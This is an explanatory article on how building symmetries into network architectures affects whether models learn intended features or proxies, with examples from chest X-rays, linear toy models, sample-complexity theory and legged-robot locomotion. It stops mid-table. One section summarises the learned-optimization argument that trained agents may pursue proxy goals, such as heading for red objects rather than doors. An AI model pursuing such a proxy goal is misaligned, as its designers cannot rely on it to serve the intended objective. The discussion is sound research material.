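# Using built-in symmetries to make intended features cheaper to learn than proxies

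## Proxies, their cost, and what a built-in symmetry is

A neural network tends to learn whichever predictive feature of the input is easiest to learn, and often that is not the feature its designers intended. One way to intervene is to build a symmetry into the architecture, which guarantees that the network will treat an input and, say, its mirror image in matching ways. This changes which features are easy to learn and makes some impossible for the network to learn.

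Chest X-rays are a well-studied example of the problem. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that the drain shows clearly on the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard image network on about 2,300 X-rays. Three quarters of the images with a collapsed lung had a drain, and three quarters of those without a collapsed lung had no drain. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random disease-free one. Guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent. On images with only one of the two, it fell to 0.226, so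 it ranked the wrong image higher in more than three pairs out of four. The test set had only 100 images, but the figures are averages over ten training runs and the gap is very large.

The collapsed lung is the *intended feature*, meaning the property of the input (or, for an agent, the goal) that the designer wants the output to depend on. The drain is a *proxy*, a feature or goal that accompanies the intended one in training but not reliably elsewhere. Much of the literature calls this a "shortcut" or "spurious feature". *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a spurious correlation in the data can be harmless, and becomes a shortcut only when the model relies on it. A model can also rely on a proxy even when it has learned the intended feature. When Kina and Petersen rescaled the finished network's scores separately for images with and without a drain,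 AUROC came to 0.73 on both kinds of test image. The network's internal representation already contained the signs of disease, but its final layers had given the drain more weight.

Researchers can detect that a network relies on a proxy without knowing the proxy in advance. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out parts of chest X-rays and found that networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs showing, for all five conditions they tried. A network trained and tested with the whole lung region removed scored 0.74 on pneumonia, against 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the camera angle. Some of the performance without the lungs is legitimate, since an enlarged heart or fluid at the edge of the lung can show outside the blacked-out region, but the pneumonia result is harder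 to explain this way.

### What a feature costs

The *cost* of a feature is how many examples, parameters or computing steps a given architecture needs before it relies on that feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this cost by treating learning as compression. Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, L, and correcting its imperfect predictions takes a further e bits per training example. With N examples the total is L + N·e bits, and the learner ends up with the rule with the smallest total.

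Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proxy takes 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per example, while the intended feature takes 1,100 bits and wastes nothing. The intended feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per example, so it uses fewer bits in total only after 2,000 examples. If a different architecture can express the intended feature in 300 bits, that crossover drops to 400 examples, with the data unchanged. Marty and colleagues note that L depends on the learner in this way, because a learning algorithm can have prior knowledge about the task built into its basic operations.

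By the same arithmetic, if the proxy predicts the training labels as well as the intended feature does, the intended feature saves nothing per example, and no amount of further data of the same kind will lead the network to favor it. Something close to this happened in a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Each image joined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to give the label perfectly. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the photograph was swapped. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies altered this result.

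More data can also hurt. In the compression account, a learner with enough examples eventually switches from the intended feature to complicated cues specific to the training environments, if those cues predict slightly better. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with an easy color cue and a hard-to-memorize watermark, and the networks switched between features as the theory predicted.

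### Predictive features and available ones

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how well it predicts the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial data sets that let them set each one separately.

Every example began as two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched it at most that often. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and added the two together. Raising the shortcut's factor makes the shortcut larger in the input but no more informative. After training a network on 3,200 such examples, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two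 features. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. The researchers therefore defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

When the two features were equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied on the more available one. With enough amplification, it relied on the shortcut even when the shortcut was the worse predictor. One example network plotted in the paper had a bias of 0.53.

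With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times more than the core feature, the bias grew as the researchers added layers. It also grew with nonlinearity, which lets a network compute more than weighted sums. Purely linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, whether the units were ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) or tanh (which flattens large ones).

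The paper supports this with a calculation for very wide two-layer networks. In a linear network, sensitivity to a feature does not depend on its availability. A ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ of about 1.04. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the worse predictor if that feature's amplification is roughly a quarter higher. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias.

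Amplification has ordinary counterparts, such as how much of an image a feature fills. Hermann and colleagues drew the shortcut as a colored circle and the core feature as a colored square. An image network favored the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even when the circle was less predictive. Applying extra nonlinear transformations to the core feature, which the network then had to undo, had a similar effect. In photographs of land and water birds, where the background was the proxy, enlarging the bird or graying out the background made the network more accurate on birds in the "wrong" setting.

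Later work complicates the earlier finding about linear networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the same family of mathematical tools, which break a network's output into components that it learns at different strengths. It finds that shortcut features correspond to the strong components in linear networks too, and that shortcut features in real data follow the same pattern of being less predictive but more available. So nonlinearity probably makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause.

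### The same worry about goals

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, extended the concern from features to goals. They considered networks that search among possible actions for ones that score well on some internal objective. Training selects such a network by its behavior, so its internal objective only has to agree with the designer's on the training data. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects.

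The paper gives two reasons to expect agents to learn proxies. The first is that proxies take less computation to pursue. An agent with the designer's true goal must work out, each time it acts, which nearby things serve that goal, whereas training has already done that work for an agent that directly pursues a good proxy. The paper compares this with evolution, noting that a child whose only goal was to spread its genes would have to reason out why it should avoid stubbing its toe. The second reason is that many objectives besides the intended one fit the training data, and some of them are almost certainly shorter to write down. The paper presents both reasons as arguments rather than measurements. Later experiments with agents playing the video game CoinRun provided an example of an agent learning a proxy.

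### Groups, orbits and a mirror

A *group* is a set of reversible transformations in which doing one after another always gives a transformation in the set. For example, all rotations of an object form a group. The smallest interesting group has two members, leaving the object alone and mirroring it, since mirroring twice is the same as leaving it alone.

Suppose a wheeled robot has a distance sensor on each side, reading *l* on the left and *r* on the right. Mirroring the scene swaps the readings. The *orbit* of an input is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can turn it into, so the orbit of (l, r) consists of (l, r) and (r, l). Mirroring doesn't change whether anything stands within a meter of the robot, so a function that computes this should have *invariance*, meaning that its output stays the same when a transformation in the group is applied to its input. Steering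 should have *equivariance*, meaning that the output transforms in step with the input. If the robot should turn 10 degrees right in one scene, it should turn 10 degrees left in the mirrored scene. Equivariance is written f(gx) = g·f(x) for every transformation g and input x, and invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the output.

Ordinary networks do not have such properties by accident. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives a small example in which a single standard component, ReLU, breaks the symmetry. A half turn sends the point (1, 1) to (−1, −1). ReLU leaves (1, 1) unchanged but sends (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which is not the half turn of (1, 1).

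There are several ways to put it back. For the steering robot, with positive angles meaning right, they look like this:

| Method | What it does for the steering robot | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Weight sharing | In a rule w₁l + w₂r, forces w₂ = −w₁, leaving one free weight | Hard |
| Averaging over the group | Takes any network f and outputs ½[f(l, r) − f(r, l)] | Hard |
| Standard pose | Swaps the readings if needed so that the larger comes first, runs the network, and flips the steering sign back if it swapped | Hard |
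| Augmentation | For each training example (l, r) with angle y, adds (r, l) with angle −y | Soft |
| Loss penalty | Adds λ·[f(l, r) + f(r, l)]² to the training loss | Soft |

A *hard constraint* is a symmetry that the architecture fixes, so that no setting of the weights can break it. A *soft constraint* encourages the symmetry through transformed examples or a penalty, but the model can still break it. An *unconstrained model* does not have the symmetry built in.

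Each method has drawbacks. For images, weight sharing usually takes the form of a group convolution, which applies each learned filter in every orientation the group allows, so memory and running time grow with the size of the group. Averaging works with any network but needs one run per transformation, and for a continuous group such as all rotations it can only use a sample of the transformations. Standard pose (also called canonicalization) needs a single run, but its output can jump when the input changes slightly. In the robot's case, the robot should steer straight ahead when *l* = *r*, but the network may steer 10 degrees right when *l* is slightly larger, and therefore 10 degrees left when *r* is. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the same problem with nearly symmetric three-dimensional shapes, where a tiny dent can cause a large rotation of the reference pose.

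Augmentation is the easiest of the five to apply because it works with any architecture and any symmetry group. But the network has to learn the symmetry, so the symmetry holds only approximately and may fail on inputs unlike those in training. This is a serious weakness when the goal is to avoid proxies, because those are the same inputs on which relying on a proxy causes errors.

Penalties can also target a proxy when no simple group of transformations is available for it. Kina and Petersen tried a penalty based on the difference in average score between images with and without a drain, computed separately for patients with and without the disease. The parameter λ sets how much weight this difference gets relative to ordinary accuracy. The penalty requires someone to label which images show a drain.

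A symmetry does not help against every proxy. For example, a mirror-invariant network could still detect a chest drain, because the drain remains recognizable when mirrored.

### When the symmetry fits and when it does not

A built-in symmetry is an assumption about the task, and it can be wrong. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) take an input x and its transformed version gx, and classify the symmetry by whether gx ever occurs in the data and, if so, whether the true function respects the symmetry there. Their example is a digit classifier that is invariant under a half turn.

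A 0 turned upside down is still a 0. The rotated image occurs in the data and has the label that the symmetry requires, so this is *correct equivariance*. What the network learns from one image applies to the other without extra training.

Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so a rotation-invariant network must give both digits the same answer even though their labels differ. This is called *incorrect equivariance*. The network will get one of the two wrong however long it trains. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting error, which matters for robot arms with imperfect symmetries. Similarly, forcing a medical imaging model to ignore which hospital an image came from can remove a shortcut, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that it can also suppress real differences between patients.

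An upside-down 4 is not a digit, so the symmetry links an input that occurs to one that never does, and no example contradicts it. This is called *extrinsic equivariance*. Earlier work found that it sometimes helps, but Wang and colleagues show that it can also do harm.

All three types occur in this one task, so there is no single answer to whether digit recognition has half-turn symmetry. The types also depend on the data as much as on the digits. If the dataset also included upside-down 4s labeled 4, the symmetry would become correct for 4s but not for 6s and 9s.

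## How a symmetry decides between two features that fit the training data

Suppose a linear model takes two numbers, u and v, and outputs a·u + b·v, where a and b are its weights. It is trained to output u. The intended feature is u and the proxy is v, which equals 3u in every training example. The training inputs might be (1, 3), (−2, −6) and (0.5, 1.5), with targets 1, −2 and 0.5.

Since v equals 3u throughout the training data, the output on that data is (a + 3b)·u, and every pair of weights with a + 3b = 1 fits perfectly. The pair a = 1, b = 0 uses only the intended feature, the pair a = 0, b = 1/3 uses only the proxy, and infinitely many other pairs mix the two. All of these pairs would fit more data of the same kind equally well.

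The training method therefore determines which fit the model learns. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input, so b always changes three times as much as a. Starting from zero, the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3 and stop at a = 0.1, b = 0.3. This fit has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the perfect fits, at 0.1, compared with 0.11 for the proxy alone and 1 for the intended feature alone. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) analyzes the same smallest-weight solution because it reflects what gradient descent does in linear models with more weights than the data can determine.

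The intended feature contributes 0.1u to the output and the proxy contributes 0.3 × 3u = 0.9u. If the proxy reverses at test time, so that v = −3u, the output becomes 0.1u − 0.9u = −0.8u, which has the wrong sign for every nonzero input even though the model fitted every training example.

The split depends on the proxy's size. If v = k·u, the proxy's share is k²/(1 + k²), which is half when k = 1 and 99% when k = 10. Hermann and colleagues found that size hardly mattered in purely linear networks. But in their data, unlike here, the two features sometimes disagreed, and such examples can determine a linear model's weights whatever the scale of its inputs.

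### Adding a symmetry

Now suppose the designer builds in a hard constraint that the linear model be invariant to flipping the sign of v. Then a·u + b·v = a·u − b·v for all inputs, so b = 0. The only perfect fit left is a = 1, and the model outputs u regardless of the proxy's value.

Invariance to flipping the sign of u forces a = 0 in the same way. The model then still fits the training data exactly, using only the proxy, with b = 1/3. When the proxy reverses, the model outputs −u, which is worse than the unconstrained model's −0.8u.

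The task also has a symmetry involving both inputs. If u and v both change sign, the correct output changes sign too. Every linear model of the form a·u + b·v already has this property, called equivariance, so requiring it rules out none of these models and leaves the 10/90 split unchanged.

| Built-in symmetry | Weights after training | Output in training | Output when the proxy reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
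| None | a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | u | −0.8u |
| Flip v, output unchanged | a = 1, b = 0 | u | u |
| Flip u, output unchanged | a = 0, b = 1/3 | u | −u |
| Flip both, output flips | a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | u | −0.8u |
| Flip both, output unchanged | a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0 |

**A symmetry makes a proxy harder to learn only if the proxy breaks the symmetry and the intended function respects it.** Flipping the sign of v changes the proxy's prediction, v/3, but not the intended one, so requiring invariance to that flip rules out the proxy. Requiring invariance to flipping u rules out the intended function instead. When both signs flip, both predictions change as the symmetry requires, so the constraint doesn't favor either function.

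The symmetry blocks only the part of the proxy that the transformation changes, so it usually removes less of the proxy than it does in the linear model. A more flexible model that is invariant to the sign of v can still use |v|. For example, it could take the sign of its output from u and the size from |v|/3, which fits the training data and satisfies the constraint. The output would stay correct if v changed sign, but it would be 2u if v became 6u.

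### What training error can reveal

Flipping v turns the training input (1, 3) into (1, −3), and flipping u turns it into (−1, 3). Neither occurs in training, so both constraints are extrinsic and no training example contradicts them. In the last row of the table, however, (1, 3) and (−1, −3) can both occur in training, with targets 1 and −1, so a model that must give them the same answer has a visible training error.

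Training error can even be lower under the wrong constraint. Many training methods penalize large weights, and the proxy needs a smaller weight because its values are three times as large. Suppose u² averages 1 and the penalty is a² + b². The model restricted to the intended feature then outputs only 0.5u, with a mean squared error of 0.25, while the model restricted to the proxy outputs 0.9u, with an error of 0.01. Without a penalty, both models reach zero error, but gradient descent with a small step size reduces the error nine times as fast for the proxy. A designer who tried both constraints and kept the one that trained better would therefore keep the one that makes the model use the proxy.

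Data with the proxy reversed would show which symmetry is correct. Wang and colleagues define their types of equivariance assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution. If that distribution contained inputs with v = −3u as well as v = 3u, flipping v would be correct equivariance and flipping u would be incorrect. The inputs (1, 3) and (−1, 3) would both occur, with targets 1 and −1, and a model invariant to the sign of u would have to give both the same output. If the two inputs are equally common, its best output is 0, with a squared error of 1. This error is an instance of the lower bound that Wang and colleagues prove for invariant regression, which is the variance of the correct output within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. The bound is zero on the original training data, because no orbit there contains two different targets.

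An extrinsic constraint sometimes raises training error. Wang and colleagues place four points in three dimensions so that the sign of the third coordinate gives the class. A linear model can separate the classes with a plane. A linear model that is invariant to flipping the third coordinate can use only the first two, where each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. No straight line separates the classes there, so the model gets at most three points right. They found the same kind of harm in neural networks trained on two spirals at different heights, where an invariant network had to learn the spirals instead of the height.

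Unlike the u and v example, those four points contain nothing else that a linear model could use to predict the answer. Removing the intended feature raises training error only when the remaining features fit the data worse, and a good proxy fits the data just as well.

### Splitting a function in two

Most theory on built-in symmetries is about how much a correct one helps. Much of it starts by splitting any function f into its average over the group, which is symmetric, and a remainder, which averages to zero. For example, if f = 0.1u + 0.3v and the group flips the sign of v, the average is ½[(0.1u + 0.3v) + (0.1u − 0.3v)] = 0.1u, and the remainder is 0.3v.

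Elesedy and Zaidi prove that averaging a learned function f over a symmetry's transformations lowers its expected squared error, provided that the true function respects the symmetry and transformed inputs are as common as the originals. The reduction is exactly the mean square of the part of f that averaging removes, so it is zero only if f was already symmetric on the data. This holds for nonlinear functions and for any training method.

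Suppose the proxy has its training sign in half the cases and the reverse sign in the other half, and u² averages 1. The unconstrained model's squared error is 0 in the first half and 1.8² = 3.24 in the second, or 1.62 on average. The averaged model outputs 0.1u, so its average squared error is 0.9² = 0.81. The difference is 0.81, which matches the mean square of 0.3v, 0.09 × 9.

On the original training distribution, where v is always 3u, the condition about equally common inputs fails and the result reverses. Averaging raises the error from 0 to 0.81 because it removes the proxy's contribution after training, when the intended feature's weight is 0.1. Training under the constraint instead lets that weight grow to 1.

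*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) studies a general version of this situation, in which the symmetric features of the input are correlated with features that break the symmetry. It shows that for linear regression with a penalty on the weights, adding every transformed copy of each training example gives the same solution as building in the invariance. So augmentation, which is usually a soft constraint, acts as a hard one here. Averaging over the transformations only at test time gives a different solution.

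Lawrence and colleagues prove that training under the constraint never raises the expected error when there are more examples than weights, the inputs are normally distributed and there is no penalty. This holds even when some orientations of the data are more common than others. Averaging only at test time has no such guarantee, and its error can grow without limit as the correlation between the two kinds of feature strengthens.

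When a model has more weights than training examples, which is closer to the situation of large networks, the constraint can hurt performance. In a simplified model with very strong correlations, Lawrence and colleagues show that the constrained solution varies more between training sets than the unconstrained one, provided there are fewer correlated pairs of features than examples. A feature that breaks the symmetry can still carry information about the label, which the constrained model cannot use. They calculate error on new data from the training distribution, where the correlation still holds and relying on the proxy does no harm.

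### How many examples a correct symmetry saves

For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi give the saving exactly. Let there be d independent, normally distributed inputs, n training examples and label noise with variance σ², and let D be the number of independent directions in weight space that average to zero under the group. If n is greater than d + 1, averaging the fitted model lowers its expected squared error by

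σ² · D / (n − d − 1).

For a reflection that flips one input, D = 1. For all permutations of the inputs, D = d − 1, because only the sum of the inputs is unaffected by reordering. With 20 inputs and 50 examples, the ordinary model's expected error above the noise is 20/29 of σ². The reflection removes 1/20 of this error, and the permutations remove 19/20. In linear regression, the reduction depends on how many possible functions the group rules out. It is not proportional to the group's size, since the permutation group has more than two quintillion members. The same formula covers equivariant outputs, where D is the number of directions, among all linear maps, that average to zero.

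Averaging helps even without noise when there are clearly fewer examples than inputs. The data then leave some weights undetermined, and the smallest-weight solution puts part of the signal in the wrong directions. This resembles the u and v example, except that more data of the same kind removes this error but would not remove the reliance on v.

Nonlinear functions behave differently. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, consider kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function to the data under a penalty on its complexity. They find that the expected error above the noise shrinks in proportion to

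(σ² · V / n)^(s / (s + d/2)),

where n is the number of examples and s is the number of derivatives the true function has. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits, in which each orbit counts as a single point.

A finite group divides the volume of the input space by its number of members, |G|, so n examples are as useful as n × |G| examples would be without the symmetry. For example, smooth functions on a circle are sums of waves, with one sine and one cosine at each frequency. If the function must not change under a left-right reflection, only one of the two can remain at each frequency. The learner then has about half as many coefficients to estimate from noisy data, so it needs about half as many examples.

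A continuous group, such as all rotations, also lowers the dimension d, which changes the exponent. Three points in space have nine coordinates, but if position and orientation don't matter, three side lengths determine the triangle. For a target with s = 6, cutting the error tenfold takes about 56 times as many examples in nine dimensions and about 18 times as many in three. For m points, the dimension falls from 3m to 3m − 6. If the order of the points doesn't matter either, this symmetry multiplies the effective number of examples by m!, the number of possible orders.

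Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by a constant factor. Their results assume that the true function is exactly invariant and that the inputs lie in a bounded space without edges, such as a sphere. The results apply to kernel methods, which some very wide networks resemble, and may not hold for ordinary networks. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), an earlier analysis on spheres, finds that the saving approaches |G| only as the sample grows.

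In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tried to measure the |G|-fold saving directly with a small experiment. Adly trained small networks to classify points in a ring by angle, with a pattern that repeated up to 12 times around the circle. At 12 repeats, a network that averaged over the 12 correct rotations reached 80% accuracy with 400 examples, while an ordinary network needed 6,400. The ratio of 16 is close to the predicted 12, but Adly tried only sample sizes that doubled each time, and the averaging network needed 1,600 examples in a rerun. The more conservative confidence interval for how the saving grows with group size includes zero, and a test with more closely spaced sample sizes was inconclusive.

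Adly got a clearer result by comparing the correct symmetry with a wrong one. A network that averaged over the same number of rotations, but by the wrong angle, fell further behind the correct network as the group grew, so the constraint had to match the task. It is less certain whether the wrong rotations were also worse than no constraint. For the larger groups, a network trained on correctly rotated copies but without averaging at test time failed to reach 80% at any sample size.

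More recent theory mostly refines the conditions. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) tightens a standard bound on the gap between training and test error when both the model and the data are symmetric, and warns that constraining the model may not help in practice if the data lack the symmetry. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) derives separate bounds for models with no symmetry, models that put each input into a standard pose, and models that average or are invariant by design. Averaging can also take too much computation, since even 20 points have 20! orderings. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) finds that the computation needed for averaging grows linearly with the size of the group for exact symmetry but only logarithmically for approximate symmetry. But approximate symmetry leaves the model some room to use a proxy.

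### Fewer examples or no proxy

A symmetry can help a model avoid a proxy without reducing the number of examples it needs, and vice versa. In the u and v example, a single noise-free training example is enough for a perfect fit with or without the constraint on v, but the constraint changes the output from −0.8u to u when the proxy is reversed. Conversely, a symmetry that both features respect can reduce the number of examples needed to learn each of them, but the model may still rely on the proxy as much as before.

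The guarantees do not distinguish good symmetries from bad ones in this respect. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) analyzes classification assuming only that some invariant rule labels all the naturally occurring data correctly, not that transformed inputs are as common as the originals. Adding transformed copies to the training set improves the guarantee when the model can express such a rule, though other methods do better. If the model can fit the data only with a rule that breaks the symmetry, adding the copies can reduce accuracy.

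The u and v example becomes a classification task if the label is the sign of u. Flipping u is the harmful symmetry, but it meets Shao and colleagues' condition, because the sign of v is invariant to this flip and labels every training input correctly. The theory then guarantees low error from few examples, and a model that uses only the proxy achieves this as long as v = 3u. The guarantee doesn't cover reversed inputs, because they are not part of the distribution.

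Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that a hard constraint does hold on such inputs. If the symmetry fits the rule above, this keeps a proxy from coming back when the data change.

In one of Lawrence and colleagues' experiments, this protection lowers accuracy on objects in their usual orientations. ModelNet40 is a collection of three-dimensional computer models of everyday objects in 40 categories, most of them in a consistent orientation. Orientation carries some information about the category, since a simple predictor given only a measure of orientation was right 12.5% of the time, against 8.9% after random rotations. On test objects in their usual orientations, an unconstrained network reached 78% accuracy and a rotation-invariant network reached 60%. When the researchers rotated the test objects at random, the unconstrained network fell to 17%. The invariant network's answers do not depend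 on orientation, so rotation leaves its accuracy at 60%. The unconstrained network is the better classifier if the objects in use will always be upright, because orientation is then a legitimate clue. If they can arrive at any angle, orientation is a proxy, and removing it lowers accuracy on upright objects by 18 points.

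## Legged robots that learn to limp

Walking robots usually have nearly mirror-symmetric bodies, but the controllers that researchers train for them often make them limp. In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) noticed this in simulated characters whose two sides were exactly alike. PhoneBot, a 48-centimeter walking robot with a smartphone as its computer, learned to keep its left foot in front and put most of the load on its right leg (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PhoneBot*).

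These controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. A network called the *policy* receives the robot's state, such as its joint angles and the speed an operator has commanded, and outputs an action, such as a target angle for each joint. Training in a simulator adjusts the policy to increase its reward, which typically depends on following the command, staying upright and not wasting energy.

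The intended behavior is a balanced gait that works on the physical robot. The proxy is a lopsided gait that earns reward in simulation, partly by exploiting the simulator's imprecise model of how feet meet the ground.

In the u and v example, the proxy and the intended feature fitted the training data equally well. Training can produce a limp, however, even when a balanced gait would earn more reward. When Hou and colleagues added mirrored training examples, the simulated PhoneBot earned more reward, earned it sooner, and varied less across five training runs. So the limp was a local optimum, meaning a gait that small changes do not improve even though a better gait exists. Its advantage is that training finds it easily. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* that once a behavior becomes slightly asymmetric, further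 training tends to increase the asymmetry.

### Symmetric decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states s and actions a, a reward r(s, a), the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the probability p₀(s) of starting in state s. Let g stand for mirroring, which swaps the left and right joints and reverses sideways quantities such as lateral speed. Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, give three conditions for the process to be symmetric:

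- T(gs′ | gs, ga) = T(s′ | s, a), so mirrored actions in mirrored states have mirrored consequences.
- p₀(gs) = p₀(s), so the robot is as likely to start in a state as in its mirror image.
- r(gs, ga) = r(s, a), so mirrored behavior earns the same reward.

Under these conditions, some optimal policy is equivariant. To see why, take any optimal policy and mirror it, so that it does in state gs the mirror image of what it did in s. Every sequence of events under the old policy has a mirrored sequence under the new one, with the same probability and the same reward. The mirrored policy is therefore optimal too, and the best achievable future reward is the same from s as from gs. Now choose an optimal action a for one state in each mirrored pair and assign ga to the other. The resulting policy takes only optimal actions and is equivariant. (States that are their own mirror image need separate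 treatment, which comes below.)

So allowing only equivariant policies does not lower the best achievable reward. In *PRISM*, van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that the set of mirror-equivariant policies is no more complex than the set of all policies. But their theorem allows the two to be equally complex, so it does not guarantee that the restriction makes learning easier.

Equivariance alone does not guarantee an even gait, either. A policy that limps with the left foot in front when it starts that way, and with the right foot in front otherwise, is perfectly equivariant. The constraint excludes only a policy that favors the same leg in every situation.

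Some bad gaits are their own mirror image, so a mirror symmetry does not penalize them. For example, *Echo in the Steps* (2026) describes humanoid robots that cross narrow footholds in short two-footed hops, which leave little tolerance for a misplaced landing. To prevent this gait, the paper adds a training loss that discourages the legs from moving in unison.

Conversely, a good movement can be lopsided. Mittal and colleagues distinguish symmetry of motion, where the two sides of the body move alike, from symmetry of the task, where the robot handles mirrored goals in mirrored ways. A four-legged robot has to use its legs unevenly to climb a tall box, but it should climb a box behind it as well as one in front. Without symmetry in training, their simulated robot learned to climb in only one direction, so it turned around before climbing a box behind it and turned again on top.

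### Building the mirror into the controller

Su and colleagues trained their policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that alternates between running the current policy in simulation and updating it to favor actions that went better than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the *value function* or critic, which estimates future reward from each state. The best achievable reward is the same in mirrored states, so the value function should be invariant, while the policy should be equivariant.

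They built both properties into the networks as hard constraints. The hidden units can be pictured as pairs, where mirroring the input swaps the two members of each pair. Four weights normally connect one pair to the next. For swapped inputs to produce swapped outputs, the two "straight" weights must be equal, and so must the two "crossed" ones, which leaves two free weights. The policy's last layer turns the pairs into joint commands that mirror correctly. The critic's last layer gives both members of a pair the same weight, so swapping them does not change its estimate.

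For comparison, they trained plain PPO and PPO with mirrored augmentation. Augmentation is harder in reinforcement learning than in image classification. PPO scales each update by how much more likely the action has become since the robot took it. The robot never took the mirrored action, and a lopsided policy may have given it a tiny probability, so dividing by that probability can make training unstable. Mittal and colleagues divide by the probability of the original action instead. This works if the policy starts roughly symmetric, which they achieve with small initial weights.

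Yu and colleagues instead added a penalty for asymmetric actions to the loss. With this penalty, their simulated characters learned faster and walked more evenly. Mittal and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced asymmetry but slowed learning. They suggest this is because the penalty pushes the policy toward matching actions in mirrored states regardless of which action earns more reward, whereas augmentation favors the action that did better.

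### The first step from a standstill

A hard constraint causes trouble when a state is its own mirror image. Suppose a two-legged robot is standing with its feet together and is told to walk straight ahead. Mirroring leaves this state unchanged (gs = s), so equivariance requires the action to be its own mirror image too. Both legs must then do the same thing, and the robot cannot lift just one foot to take a step.

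The argument that an equivariant optimal policy exists has one exception. Lifting the left foot and lifting the right foot may be equally good, but an equivariant policy with a single output cannot choose either. A policy that chooses each foot with equal probability would still be equivariant, but robots often run the policy without randomness.

Su and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a phase signal, a clock for the stepping cycle, to the input. Suppose each leg has its own phase and the two are half a cycle apart. If the left leg is at 0 degrees and the right at 180, mirroring puts the left at 180 and the right at 0. The two phases are never equal, so no state is its own mirror image, and the clock determines which foot moves first.

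PhoneBot uses the same kind of clock. When the robot is commanded to stand still, its software sets the phase of both legs to 180 degrees, so the clock input is symmetric exactly when the robot does not need to step.

### Four tasks in simulation

Su and colleagues tested the three versions on simulated four-legged robots. In one task, the robot rose onto its hind legs and pushed open a door with its front legs. The other three tasks were dribbling a ball, turning on the hind legs to a commanded heading, and walking on the hind legs over slopes of up to 11.3 degrees. The team trained each version three times per task.

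The hard constraint reached the highest reward during training on all four tasks and needed the fewest samples to reach a given reward. Augmentation generally reached a higher reward than plain PPO by the end of training but usually learned no faster. Su and colleagues point out that an augmented policy still has to learn how to act in each of two mirrored states.

After training, the gains varied widely by task. In dribbling, average reward was 431.9 with the hard constraint, 430.5 with augmentation and 427.0 with plain PPO, a range of about 1%. In turning, the hard constraint reduced average heading error only slightly, from 0.265 radians with plain PPO to 0.254, but it reduced the energy used to move by about 9%. Augmentation used more energy than plain PPO.

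The gaits differed more than these averages show. In turning, all three plain PPO policies learned to stand with one foot ahead of the other, which made the body shake. The right foot was in front in two runs and behind in the third, so chance probably determined the side. On slopes, the plain policy sometimes stepped backward or slipped, and it covered half as much distance as the equivariant policy in the same time. The augmented policy alternated its feet better but still sometimes dragged one.

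### What the door results show

The door task has a left-hand and a right-hand version, so Su and colleagues could train each policy on one or both. A trial succeeded if the robot opened the door at least 60 degrees and walked through. They measured imbalance as the difference between the left and right success rates, as a percentage of their average, so it ranges from 0 to 200.

| Method | Doors in training | Mean success (%) | Best run (%) | Left-right imbalance |
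|---|---|---|---|---|
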